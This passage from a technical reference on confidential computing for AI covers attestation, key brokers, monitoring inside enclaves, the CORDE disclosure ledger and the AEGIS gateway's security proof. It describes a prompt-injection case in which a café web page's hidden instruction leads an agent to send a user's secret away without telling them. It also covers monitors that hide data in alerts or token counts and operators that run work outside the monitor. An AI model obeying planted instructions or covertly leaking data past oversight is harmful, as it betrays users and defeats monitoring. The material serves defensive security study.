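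A client can in principle use response time to work out the maximum distance to a machine. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so an answer within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. Attestation is far too slow for this. It took 1.16 seconds in EnclaveX, long enough for a signal to travel more than 100,000 kilometres and back. A simpler challenge would be faster, but it would show only that someone with the right key is nearby, and that person could be a thief with a copy of the key.

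All three methods therefore depend on someone who knows which machines are in the building, preferably an outside inspector and not the cloud company.

### Repeated checks

An attestation report describes a machine as it was when the processor signed the report, and an attacker may take over the machine a minute later. One of Privasys's September advisories concerned this gap between checking a machine and using it.

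Checking more often limits how much data a client could send to a compromised machine, but it takes time. At EnclaveX's speed, a check before every ten-second summary adds about 12% to the waiting time. An hourly check adds about 0.03%, but the client could send up to an hour's notes to a compromised machine before the next check.

Repeating a check helps only if the evidence can change, but the launch measurement stays the same. To detect an attack on software already in memory, the hospital needs measurements that the machine takes while running, and few of these may be available during the handshake. A later report might reveal a changed setting, such as debug mode, unless the attacker has already restored it, as DDRop's researchers did.

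The list of approved software can also change between checks. Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. An operator who withheld new lists could presumably keep using a withdrawn program for up to a day. Meta's virtual machines get the time from an authenticated outside source and then track it with a processor clock that the hypervisor can't alter, so the operator can't extend this period by turning back the clock.

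With TLSLatch, an open connection keeps its original approval even if the two sides change their encryption keys. Its batch mode uses one report to confirm many connections afterwards. This saves time, but the hospital may find out that it reached the wrong machine only after sending the notes. For patient data, the hospital should therefore check every new connection before sending anything, close connections after a fixed time, and reconnect whenever it raises its minimum firmware version.

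## Releasing keys only to approved code

The AI company has to decide which rented machines may decrypt its weights. Large services start and stop machines all the time, so the company can't approve each one by hand, and a key sealed to one machine's TPM can't be unsealed on another. The company therefore uses a **key broker**, a service that releases decryption keys only to machines whose attestation passes its policy.

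### From the owner to protected memory

The weights and their key travel by different routes. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how a model's owner can deliver it to machines that someone else runs, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists the messages between machine and broker. Together they give seven steps:

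1. **Encryption.** The AI company encrypts the weights and puts the ciphertext in the cloud company's storage. It sends the key and the release policy to the broker.
2. **Request.** A confidential virtual machine starts, and an agent inside it contacts the broker.
3. **Evidence.** The agent collects the processor and GPU reports and sends them to the broker.
4. **Appraisal.** The broker forwards the reports to an attestation service, which compares them with the policy and the reference values.
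5. **Token.** If everything matches, the broker returns a token that confirms the result.
6. **Release.** The agent presents the token and asks for the weights' key. The broker sends it over an encrypted channel, which must end inside the attested machine.
7. **Decryption.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the inference server loads them.

The cloud company stores and moves the weights but never has the key. The attestation service may send GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service or processor evidence to Intel's, and it gets its reference values from a separate service. A wrong answer from any of these services could admit an untrustworthy machine, so they are all part of the trusted computing base.

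Kubernetes posed a further problem for Confidential AI because one virtual machine can run many containers (packaged programs). The containers start after the machine launches, so the launch measurement doesn't cover them, and containers on the same machine share the same attestation. With that evidence alone, any container could fetch another's key. In Confidential AI's design, the broker must therefore also identify the container requesting a key. A container with a different image or different start-up arguments gets the encrypted weights but no key.

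### One policy, two machines

A short policy for releasing the key to the model weights might contain the five rules below. The minimum firmware version is the one AMD gives for the Fabricked flaw, and the measurement is a made-up example.

| Rule | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware is AMD SEV-SNP on an EPYC 9004 | EPYC 9004 | EPYC 9004 |
| Firmware is at least 0x1C | 0x1C | **0x1B** |
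| Launch measurement is 7c1e… | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Debug mode is off | Off | Off |
| Valid GPU evidence is present, with confidential mode on | Present | Present |
| **Result** | **Key released** | **Key refused** |

Machine B runs the approved software on genuine hardware, but its hypervisor could still use the Fabricked attack to read the weights. The broker therefore does not release the key, so B has only the encrypted weights.

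The broker should also refuse evidence with missing or empty fields, unlike the flawed version of Cocos AI's software. A real policy would also cover later firmware fixes, hyperthreading and which chips are approved.

### How a measurement comes to mean something

The value 7c1e… is meaningful only once someone connects it to a program that people can examine. The reproducible builds described earlier make that connection, but ordinary builds often differ from one run to the next. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, attributes this to timestamps, software dependencies without a fixed version, and files that the build tools join in a varying order. AWS's standard tool for building Nitro Enclaves, its isolated virtual machines, generally doesn't produce identical results either.

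If a build isn't reproducible, the developer can use a trusted builder such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement linking the program to its source. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes this as a common alternative. The hospital then has to trust the builder. An attestable build reduces how much trust is needed by running the compiler inside a TEE, which issues a hardware-signed proof of the compiler's inputs and outputs.

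A service consists of more than one program, so the developer also needs a **signed manifest**, a list of the service's parts and their hashes. The list should include container images, start-up commands, settings and model files, and the launch measurement has to cover either the manifest or the key that checks its signature. Omissions are a common weakness. According to Gloria Z, Trail of Bits' audit of Meta's service heavily emphasized incomplete measurements, including those of feature flags and environment variables that change what a program does.

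Two different models can have the same hash, even with a sound hash function, if the software joins their weights without marking where each one ends. For example, the weights 20 and 41 give the same string, 2041, as the weights 204 and 1.

A **transparency log** is a public, append-only record that shows everyone the same list of approved software. Suppose the AI company wants to give one hospital a version that copies the hospital's notes. If the hospital's client accepts only logged versions, the company has to publish that version where other customers and researchers can find it.

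The log's operator might show different lists to different readers (a split view) or present an old list as current. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that readers can detect this by comparing what they see or by relying on independent witnesses. Alternatively, the log itself can run in a TEE.

A valid attestation doesn't show that the code is harmless. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs a personal AI assistant in a Nitro Enclave and confirms that it matches their own image exactly. The attestation is valid, but the assistant sends every prompt to Anthropic's Claude models, which run outside the enclave, so Anthropic receives the data. An auditor still has to read the code to find out where the data goes.

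### When two programs must recognise each other

The inference service may need to check the broker too. If the service encrypts stored user data with a key from the broker, a fake broker could supply a key that the operator knows. Writing each program's measurement into the other leads to an endless loop, because updating one program changes its measurement, which then has to be updated in the other.

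The toy hash from earlier, the remainder after dividing by 97, shows why it is hard for two programs to contain each other's measurements. Suppose the broker's program is 12 followed by the inference service's measurement, and the inference service's program is 34 followed by the broker's measurement. If the broker starts with 00 in place of the service's measurement, its program is 1200 and its measurement is 36. The inference service's program is then 3436, with measurement 41. Writing 41 into the broker changes the broker's measurement to 77, so the inference service must be updated too, which changes the broker's measurement again, to 21. Each round adds 41 to the broker's measurement, modulo 97, so the updates never end. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two programs that contain each other's measurements.

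Imamura groups earlier solutions into five kinds:

- A trusted third party distributes the measurements.
- Each program receives a list from outside and checks it with credentials that only certain hardware offers.
- The measurements go into a field of the report that the launch measurement doesn't cover.
- The programs exploit the way a particular chip calculates measurements.
- Every machine runs the same image, so each can compare the other's measurement with its own.

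The last one needs neither a third party nor special hardware, but every machine then has to carry the code for every role.

Imamura's own solution, from August 2026, stores no measurements at all. It uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, a classical result about computable functions. For any computable behaviour f that takes a program's source code as an extra input, there is a program e with

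φ_e(x) = f(e, x)

where φ_e(x) is what program e computes from input x. In other words, a program can always use its own source code. The theorem extends to several programs. For a broker A and an inference service B, it guarantees a pair that satisfies

φ_A(x) = f_A(A, B, x) and φ_B(x) = f_B(A, B, x)

so each can use the other's source as well as its own.

The proof also gives a method for writing such programs. A and B contain the same block of data, which holds the main code of both and a function that assembles a full program. When A needs B's source, the function joins the standard parts, the data block and B's main code. Because the function inserts the block, the block doesn't have to contain a copy of itself, and the text stays finite. A then builds B from this source, measures the result and compares it with the measurement in B's attestation report. The build must be reproducible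 for the two measurements to match.

Imamura tested the method on two small Nitro Enclaves. Each took just under seven seconds to rebuild the other and derive its reference values, compared with about 0.07 seconds to reconstruct and hash the source alone. A real inference service would take longer to rebuild. An attestable build could avoid the wait, but the programs would have to trust the hardware that ran the build.

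The enclaves derived the right values but did not attest to each other. A separate pair of Python programs completed the exchange, but they used software TPMs and accepted the TPMs' keys without checking them. The experiments therefore show that the construction works, but not that a complete system built on it is secure.

Updates are the main practical drawback. Because A and B depend on each other, patching one changes both measurements, and the AI company has to redeploy the pair. The new broker then needs the old one's keys, and someone has to approve the transfer.

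### Who can change the policy

Suppose machine B is the only spare during an outage. Whoever administers the broker can lower the firmware minimum from 0x1C to 0x1B so that B receives the key. The same person could approve a program that copies patients' notes to another server. As with sealed storage, whoever signs updates has the same power if the policy accepts any signed version. Even if the AI company has removed every administrator from its inference machines, much of their power has moved to the broker and the update process.

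Confidential AI combines into one policy the rules that infrastructure, application and security teams would normally manage separately. One policy is easier to audit, but a single stolen account may be enough to defeat it. This weakness has four main remedies.

**Several approvers.** The broker can require signatures from, say, the AI company and an outside auditor before it accepts a policy change, so a thief who steals one signing key can't change the policy. Requiring several signatures gives the hospital little protection if all the approvers work for the AI company, and none if they sign without reading the code.

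A key can be split among several brokers so that no single broker can release it. For example, if the key is 42, the owner can choose the line y = 42 + 10x and give three brokers its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 52, 62 and 72. Any two brokers can combine their shares to work out the line and find the key, which is its height at x = 0. Real schemes use modular arithmetic, so that one share alone fits every possible key equally well.

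*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens et al., 2026) uses such a scheme to settle disputes about AI results. Operators publish encrypted records of requests and answers, and if someone challenges an answer, verifiers run the request again in TEEs. Each share holder checks a TEE's attestation before sending its share, and the TEE assembles the key in memory and erases it afterwards. This key decrypts users' recorded requests, but the same method could protect model weights. Splitting the key helps only if the share holders are independent. If they all take their policy from one administrator, that administrator can still decrypt everything, and a forged attestation report might pass all their checks.

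The broker can refuse to release keys to any version of the code that has not been in a public transparency log for, say, three days. A bad version can still get through, but the hospital has time to notice it and stop sending notes. The delay also holds up urgent security patches. An emergency exception would avoid this, but whoever can declare an emergency could then get keys released to a new version without the waiting period.

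Confidential AI runs its broker in a confidential virtual machine so outsiders can check its code. Checking the code isn't enough if the policy is ordinary data that an administrator can edit, because the edit doesn't change the broker's measurement. The evidence must also cover the policy or the rules for changing it. *OpenPcc* (2026) has a related requirement, that users be able to verify the root of trust independently of the operator.

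The attested broker is the best foundation because it can enforce the other rules automatically. Its measured code could require two signatures and a log entry for every change, so no administrator could act alone or in secret. Splitting the key among brokers adds the most protection when they belong to different organisations and use different hardware. A harmful version of the code can still pass every check if the auditor misses the fault.

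### Sealing and the search for abuse

If an AI company's staff cannot read prompts, they cannot see when a customer is using the model to plan a cyberattack. Automated checks of individual prompts catch only some abuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, for instance when someone repeatedly probes the safeguards or spreads the work over several accounts. A monitor therefore needs some record of earlier interactions, which conflicts with a promise to retain no data.

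Anthropic at first required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30-day data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It then announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). The customer also holds the encryption keys and receives the alerts, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

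OpenAI's Private Safety Processing reviews related requests automatically and shows OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. The system began rolling out in September 2026. OpenAI's separate product for running models under confidential computing was still in closed testing in late November (*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, 2026).

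Both systems give staff less access than ordinary logging does, but customers still have to trust the monitoring software, as *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes of private AI services in general. Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow in the technical governance programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but not on its behalf, argues for putting the monitor inside the TEE. The argument has three parts:

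- The attested program can include safety filters that every request must pass.
- Flagged requests can go to a second sealed model that decides what to do, under its own privacy rules.
- An auditor can verify the whole arrangement by attestation, as a customer would, without seeing any user's data.

Companies already have a commercial reason to build most of this, since customers pay for privacy. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* makes a similar case from inside OpenAI, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties.

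Gloria Z also objects that an attestation report describes only one virtual machine, so the operator can start a second one without the monitor. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, 1% of the GPUs running hidden work would reach 10^24 operations in about 116 days. One treaty proposal from MIRI sets its strict limit at that amount.

A key broker can partly close this gap. If its policy releases the weights only to programs that contain the monitor, the cloud company can't run that model without the monitor. The AI company still can if it keeps an unencrypted copy of the weights, and the broker has no effect on other models. For treaties between states, Gloria Z considers the hardware the biggest problem, because outsiders can't inspect how the chips were designed and made.

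### Confine or declare

A monitor has to send something out, even if it is only an alert. AI agents send out much more, such as search queries based on what the user wrote. The hospital needs a way to allow these disclosures without allowing any others. CORDE, which Shiina and colleagues presented in November 2026, follows the rule "confine or declare". User data stay inside the service unless it first records the user, the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. A disclosure takes three steps:

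1. The inference service, in one TEE, sends the declaration to a ledger in another.
2. The ledger adds the declaration to its permanent record and confirms this.
3. The inference service sends the data to the declared recipient.

The data stay inside unless the ledger's confirmation arrives. A programming library enforces this order by wrapping everything derived from a user's input in a type that the program can't send out. The confirmation converts the data to a type that the program can send once, and only to the declared recipient. A separate tool checks the code for other ways out, such as writing to a file. It examined 41,622 low-level statements in under eight minutes. It doesn't cover the model server or parts of the library, so an auditor has to review those.

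The provider runs the ledger and might try to hide a record, so the ledger numbers each user's declarations. If the hospital asks for its records, the ledger signs the latest number, say 57, together with the hospital's nonce, and the hospital checks that it has received numbers 1 to 57. The provider could also run two ledgers and show the hospital the one without the record. To prevent this, every ledger has its own key pair, and before sending any notes, the hospital confirms that the inference service uses the ledger the hospital expects.

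The ledger is also a key broker. It holds the key to stored conversations and releases it only to an inference service that has the approved measurement and reports to the same ledger. A version of the service that skipped declarations would have a different measurement, so it couldn't open the conversations. The ledger creates its own identity key and never exports it, and CORDE doesn't rely on a recovery key held by people. As a result, if too many of the ledger's machines fail at once, users lose access to their records and stored conversations.

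Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE with a 32-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA H100, using 723 tasks in which an agent calls simulated online services. The average task took 154.34 seconds with declarations and 153.66 without, a difference of 0.44%. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds. The ledger handled 877 declarations a second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a declaration.

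The percentage is small partly because the tasks were slow. Declarations took about 0.8 seconds per task, so they would add around 5% if a faster model finished in 15 seconds. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, although it did equally well without CORDE. The researchers deliberately caused failures to check that undeclared data stayed inside, but they point out that such tests are not a formal proof.

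In one demonstration, a user gave the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed without telling the user. CORDE didn't prevent this, but the declaration contained the full request, so the user could find the leak. A second agent then investigated inside the TEE and sent the provider a report that explained the cause and left out the secret.

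CORDE therefore makes leaks visible but does not stop them, so it depends on someone reading the records. It also assumes that the provider will avoid misconduct that leaves evidence. A dishonest monitor could hide information in harmless-looking alerts. With eight categories and four levels of severity, each alert can carry five bits, so a thousand alerts could carry 625 bytes, enough for several patients' names and diagnoses. Shiina and colleagues describe this gradual leakage as an open problem for OpenAI's system. CORDE records such leakage but does not limit it.

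Showing every declaration to the user could also weaken abuse monitoring, because an attacker could learn which prompts set off an alert and adjust the next ones. The hospital could reduce this risk by letting only its security staff read the declarations, not individual users. That doesn't work when the attacker is the account's only user, so a provider might reasonably delay those records, although the user couldn't check what left the service during the delay.

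## A security proof for a sealed AI gateway, step by step

A security proof states the assumptions a sealed service depends on and shows that, if they hold, there is a limit on how much an attacker can learn. AEGIS, a gateway between AI agents and the companies that provide their models, is a good example because its trusted program is short and its designers published every step of the proof. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS as a safer API router, an intermediary that gives customers one address and one bill for several model providers.

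Suppose the hospital's programmers use a coding agent that reaches its models through an ordinary router. The router decrypts each request, picks one of its accounts with a provider and opens a second encrypted connection to that provider. The router's operator can therefore read any patient data in the request and change the answer. If the model tells the agent to install a software package, the operator can substitute a malicious package with a nearly identical name, and the agent will install it on the programmer's computer.

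*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports such abuse in tests of 28 paid and 400 free routers. Nine inserted malicious code into answers, 17 used cloud credentials the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet. Two attacked only under certain conditions, so a short test could have missed them.

### What the trusted program does

AEGIS puts only the part of the router that handles content inside a TEE, in this case one of AWS's Nitro Enclaves. Logins, the choice of account and billing stay on the operator's ordinary machine, the host. Each session starts with the first step below, and each request then goes through the other four:

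1. A small program on the hospital's computer, the sidecar, sends a nonce and checks the enclave's signed report. The report must contain the expected measurement, the nonce and the hash of the connection's certificate, and debug mode must be off.
2. If every check passes, the sidecar sends the request over a connection that ends inside the enclave.
3. The enclave asks the host which account to use. The host replies with the names of a provider and a policy, and the credential for that account.
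4. The enclave looks up the provider's address in a table that is part of its measured image, then forwards the request unchanged.
5. The enclave returns the answer unchanged and gives the host the token counts for billing.

The trusted path is 851 lines of code in five files. It terminates the client's connection, copies requests and answers, and holds the table of destinations. On a broader count it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open-source gateway. The trusted computing base is larger than 851 lines because it also includes the enclave toolkit, the base image and the build tools.

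The enclave and the host exchange 18 fields in two kinds of call, and none of these fields can hold a network address or any part of the request. The table allows three combinations of provider and policy, so the host's influence over where a request goes is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The hospital could audit all three destinations in advance.

AEGIS doesn't hide anything from the model provider, which receives an ordinary request. The hospital also has to trust AWS, because AEGIS runs on Nitro.

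### What the host still sees

Encryption hides the content of a request but not its size or timing. A **leakage profile** lists everything that a system allows an attacker to learn. For AEGIS it is

L = (|b|, |r|, timing, cadence, status, abort/retry, g, acct, prov, SNI, IP, rec-sizes, usage)

where |b| and |r| are the lengths of the request and the response. Cadence is the rhythm in which the answer arrives, and g is the credential that identifies the customer to the router. The profile also includes the account, the provider, the server name and address, the sizes of the encrypted records and the number of tokens used.

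The sizes and timing of encrypted packets can reveal a conversation's topic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on these features to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they projected that an eavesdropper could pick out 5 to 20% of such conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. A similar classifier might recognise questions about a particular disease.

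Xie and colleagues point out that a router's operator is better placed than an eavesdropper because it already handles every connection and can use its own provider accounts to generate training data. AEGIS also divides each answer into new records, which removes any padding that the provider added. The enclave could add its own padding, which the operator couldn't turn off without changing the measurement, but Xie and colleagues left this for future work. McDonald and Bar Or found that padding, grouping tokens and sending dummy packets each weakened their attack without stopping it.

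### Security as a game

Cryptographers define security through a game between an adversary, who tries to break the system, and a challenger, who runs it honestly. For AEGIS, the adversary controls the host, and the confidentiality game has three steps:

1. The adversary writes two requests, b₀ and b₁, that produce the same leakage.
2. The challenger tosses a coin to choose β, which is 0 or 1, and sends b_β through AEGIS.
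3. The adversary watches everything the host can see and guesses the coin's value. Its guess is β′.

The winning condition is β′ = β. Since blind guessing wins half the time, the adversary's **advantage** is

Adv_conf = |Pr[β′ = β] − 1/2|

An adversary who guesses correctly 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.25, and the largest possible advantage is 0.5. The system is secure if every efficient adversary's advantage is **negligible**, meaning that it eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in the security parameter (roughly, the key length) as that parameter grows. In other games, such as forging a signature, blind guessing almost never works, so the advantage is the probability of winning.

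The two requests must produce the same leakage because otherwise the adversary could win by comparing lengths. This limits the guarantee. Suppose two patients' notes are equally long, but the model summarises one in two lines and the other in a page. Their leakage differs, so the game doesn't cover them, and a proof based on it doesn't rule out an adversary telling the two patients apart.

To bound the advantage, a proof changes the game in small steps until the adversary has nothing left to go on. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, describes the steps that such proofs use. Some forbid an unlikely event F, such as a forged signature. If two games are identical unless F happens, the adversary's chances of winning them, Pr[S₀] and Pr[S₁], satisfy

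|Pr[S₀] − Pr[S₁]| ≤ Pr[F]

so forbidding an event with a probability of one in a thousand changes the result by at most one in a thousand. A bridging step describes the same game in another way and changes nothing. Other steps replace a value with one that nobody can practically distinguish from it.

Shoup illustrates such a replacement with ElGamal encryption, which multiplies a message by a shared secret. In the toy key exchange described earlier, the hospital and the service shared the secret 64, and all arithmetic was modulo 97. Encrypting the message 2 gives 128, which leaves the remainder 31. The replacement swaps 64 for a random number from 1 to 96. The ciphertext 31 could then come from the message 2 and the number 64, or from the message 3 and the number 75. Every other message is just as likely, so the adversary can only guess. Anyone who does better than guessing in the original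 game can therefore tell a real shared secret from a random number, which is believed to be impractical with suitable numbers of realistic size.

### Three assumptions about the hardware

Xie and colleagues model the enclave as an ideal processor that loads a program Q, runs it and signs reports about it. They make three assumptions, each of which is a game that the adversary should have only a negligible chance of winning, or of winning more often than by guessing:

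- **Execution integrity (Adv_exe).** The adversary wins if someone accepts an output that differs from what Q really produces, so that out′ ≠ Run(Q, in).
- **Memory confidentiality (Adv_iso).** The adversary chooses two secrets with L(s₀) = L(s₁). The challenger puts one of them in the enclave's memory, and the adversary wins by guessing which.
- **Unforgeable attestation (Adv_att).** The adversary wins by presenting a report that passes verification although no enclave ever produced that combination of measurement, input and output.

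The model comes from *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* by Pass, Shi and Tramèr, who say they don't claim that any existing processor provably meets it. They also study a weaker "transparent enclave", whose secrets may leak through side channels. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, by Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017), gives machine-checked proofs of similar properties, but for idealised enclaves. For AEGIS, all three hardware properties remain assumptions, and Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels in the processor.

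### The theorem and its five terms

Theorem 1 states that if the program Q reveals nothing to the host beyond the leakage profile, then

Adv_conf ≤ Adv_iso + Adv_exe + Adv_att + Adv_client + Adv_prov

The last two terms are the adversary's advantages against the encrypted connections from the hospital to the enclave and from the enclave to the provider. The proof starts with the real attack, Game 0, and changes it six times:

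| Game | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop if the sidecar accepts a forged report | Adv_att |
| 2 | Stop if the enclave does anything that Q would not do | Adv_exe |
| 3 | Describe Q's outputs to the host as a function of L alone | None, by assumption |
| 4 | Replace the hospital's traffic with an ideal channel that shows only lengths and timing | Adv_client |
| 5 | Do the same for the provider's traffic | Adv_prov |
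| 6 | Put b₀ in the enclave's memory, whichever request the coin chose | Adv_iso |

The attestation term covers a host that starts its own program and passes it off as AEGIS, and the execution term covers a host that starts AEGIS and then makes it misbehave. After Game 3, the program's outputs no longer help the adversary. Games 4 to 6 deal with what remains, the encrypted traffic and the enclave's memory. In Game 6, nothing the adversary sees depends on the coin, so its chance of winning is exactly 1/2. Adding up the terms from each step gives the bound.

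Two more theorems cover tampering. The host's chance of getting an altered request or answer accepted is at most Adv_exe + Adv_client + Adv_prov, and its chance of sending readable text to an unapproved destination is at most Adv_exe + Adv_prov. The destination theorem assumes that certificate authorities are honest. AEGIS doesn't require the provider's specific key, so a compromised authority could issue a false certificate that the enclave would accept. The guarantees don't cover availability, so the host can still make any request fail.

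### Tying the running program to its source

Theorem 1 applies to whichever program has the measurement that the sidecar expects. To know what that program does, the hospital reads the source code, checks the operator's signature and the entry in a transparency log, and builds the program itself. It then tells the sidecar to accept only the resulting measurement, m*. The anchoring lemma bounds the chance that the sidecar will nevertheless send a request to an enclave running something else:

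Adv_anch ≤ Adv_att + Adv_hash + Adv_sig

Here Adv_hash is the chance of finding two programs with the same measurement, and Adv_sig is the chance of forging the operator's signature. The lemma also requires a reproducible build. Neither the lemma nor attestation is evidence that the approved program is harmless.

### Adding up the terms

Suppose each of the five terms in Theorem 1 is 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. Their sum is 5 × 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 2⁻⁷⁷·⁷. If the hospital also counts the three terms of the anchoring lemma, the eight terms add up to exactly 2⁻⁷⁷, so the extra terms make almost no difference.

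The sum depends far more on its largest term than on the number of terms. *Limits on Key Usage* quotes a safety margin of about 2⁻⁵⁷ for a TLS connection that has encrypted 24 million full-size records with AES-GCM, a common cipher. The figure comes from the TLS 1.3 standard that IETF's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) replaced in July. If both connections reached that limit, the sum would be about 2⁻⁵⁶, regardless of the smaller terms. That is still only one chance in 70 million billion, and each connection would have to carry roughly 390 gigabytes to reach the limit.

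If someone extracts the hardware's attestation key, Adv_att is close to 1, and so is the sum. The theorem still holds, but its bound is useless because the advantage can never exceed 0.5. Attacks described earlier had this effect on AMD's and Intel's processors. A single attack can also make several terms large. The enclave keeps its connection keys in memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can probably break both channels as well.

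Cryptographers can often quantify the cryptographic terms in such a sum. For example, Bellare and Rogaway (2006) showed in *Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs and the Security of Triple Encryption* that, in an idealised model, an attacker on triple DES, an old cipher, has little advantage until about 2⁷⁸ queries. Xie and colleagues give no numbers for the hardware terms. Longer keys wouldn't necessarily make those terms smaller, because an attacker can sometimes exploit a chip's design flaw just as easily whatever the key length. The bound is therefore most useful as a list of the assumptions that have to hold, and it is not an estimate of the risk.

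### The assumption outside the sum

Game 3 adds nothing to the security bound because the theorem assumes that the program leaks nothing beyond the profile. Xie and colleagues write this condition as NonInt(Q, L), for non-interference. It requires everything the host can observe to depend only on L. That includes logs, error messages, headers, metrics, address lookups, how the program divides data into packets, and when it reuses a connection or retries. An error message that quoted one line of a patient's note would violate the condition. If the condition is false, the theorem doesn't apply, even with perfect hardware.

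Xie and colleagues support the condition with tests but don't prove it. They used the source code to list every field of the two host calls, and wrote tests to keep requests out of those fields. They captured the host's network traffic during a live answer and found only ciphertext. They also fed the relay unusual requests, such as images, tool calls and oddly divided data, to check that it copied each one exactly. A separate machine-checked model of the protocol also treats the contents of the host calls as an assumption.

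This is reasonable evidence for a program that does little more than copy data, but tests can miss an input that triggers a leak. For example, a dishonest program could hide text in the token counts by reporting 104 and 105, the standard character codes for "hi", although Xie and colleagues describe the counts as numbers that can't encode text. An auditor has to read the code to tell whether the counts are genuine. No general tool can decide this for every possible program, but Xie and colleagues think a machine-checked proof is achievable for this one small relay.

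### What the tests found

Xie and colleagues replayed four attacks from the study of malicious routers: rewriting a tool call, substituting a package, attacking only when triggered, and searching requests for secrets. All four succeeded on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. AEGIS also blocked attempts to name an unknown provider, redirect a request to the attacker's server, and swap the certificate after the check. The results are convincing for attacks that need to read or change plaintext. AEGIS doesn't try to stop attacks that use the leakage profile, and the results provide little evidence about them.

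AEGIS is fast enough for normal use. With a local stand-in for the provider, it added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without an enclave or sidecar added 3.7 milliseconds, so those two protections account for about 2. Opening a verified session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew with the size of the request, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Through three real providers, whose median response times were between 0.9 and 1.2 seconds, all 300 requests succeeded. The stand-in tests used a modified image with a different measurement, so they show the delay added by the design, not by the exact program that a hospital would verify.

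Xie and colleagues tested whether the code is easy to audit by planting ten violations, one at a time, and asking two coding agents to find them. Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight. Codex missed a mismatch between a destination's host and path, and a case in which the host could change the model named in a request. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean version. The sample is small, and the researchers knew what they had planted. A malicious author would try harder to hide a leak, so the hospital shouldn't treat a clean result from such an agent as a full audit.

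### Extending the bound to a model server

AEGIS holds no weights and keeps nothing between requests, which is why its proof can leave out storage and accelerators. A model server with persistent storage needs more terms. The following bound is this reference's own extension, a sketch and not a published theorem:

Adv_server ≤ Adv_iso + Adv_exe + Adv_att + Adv_client + Adv_seal + Adv_boot + Adv_fresh + Adv_accel + ε_leak

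The provider's channel disappears because the model now runs inside the service. Each new term has its own winning condition:

| Term | The adversary wins if | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adv_seal | It gets the disk key without starting approved software | Resetting a separate TPM |
| Adv_boot | Other software runs while the registers show the approved values | The partition-table flaw in EDK II |
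| Adv_fresh | The service accepts old data as current | Restoring a firmware TPM's old memory |
| Adv_accel | It reads data on the accelerator or on the way there, or substitutes another accelerator | Combining reports from two machines |
| ε_leak | Timing or a shared cache reveals more than the profile allows | Another customer probes the cache |

Adv_accel stands for several terms, because the GPU needs its own memory confidentiality, execution integrity and attestation, as well as a secure link to the processor.

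**Freshness** needs a separate term because sealing doesn't provide it, as *Chimera* (2026) also notes. Restarts are the dangerous moment, as Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rollbaccine*. A running program can keep check values in memory, but if an attacker crashes the machine and then restores an old disk, the restarted program can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash. The systems in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) therefore rely on a counter, as the TPM designs described earlier do, and sign it together with a hash of the whole stored state.

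Chu and colleagues distinguish detecting a rollback from recovering after one. Detection is enough to keep Adv_fresh small, since the service then stops instead of using old data. Recovery also keeps the service available, but it needs copies on other machines. Their system, Rollbaccine, makes these copies automatically. It slowed most tests by 19% or less, but reduced throughput by 71% in a mail-server test.

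**Leakage through shared caches** brings in an adversary that the AEGIS proof doesn't consider, another customer with an ordinary account. To save work, model servers keep the KV cache from earlier prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins with the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) shows how servers label these stored blocks of tokens:

h₀ = H(block₀), h_j = H(h_{j−1}, block_j)

The label doesn't include the customer, so one customer's prompt can match another's. An attacker who knows how the hospital's prompts begin can add a patient's name and try one diagnosis after another. If an answer starts sooner than usual, the hospital has probably sent the same text recently. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the time difference grows with the length of the matching text.

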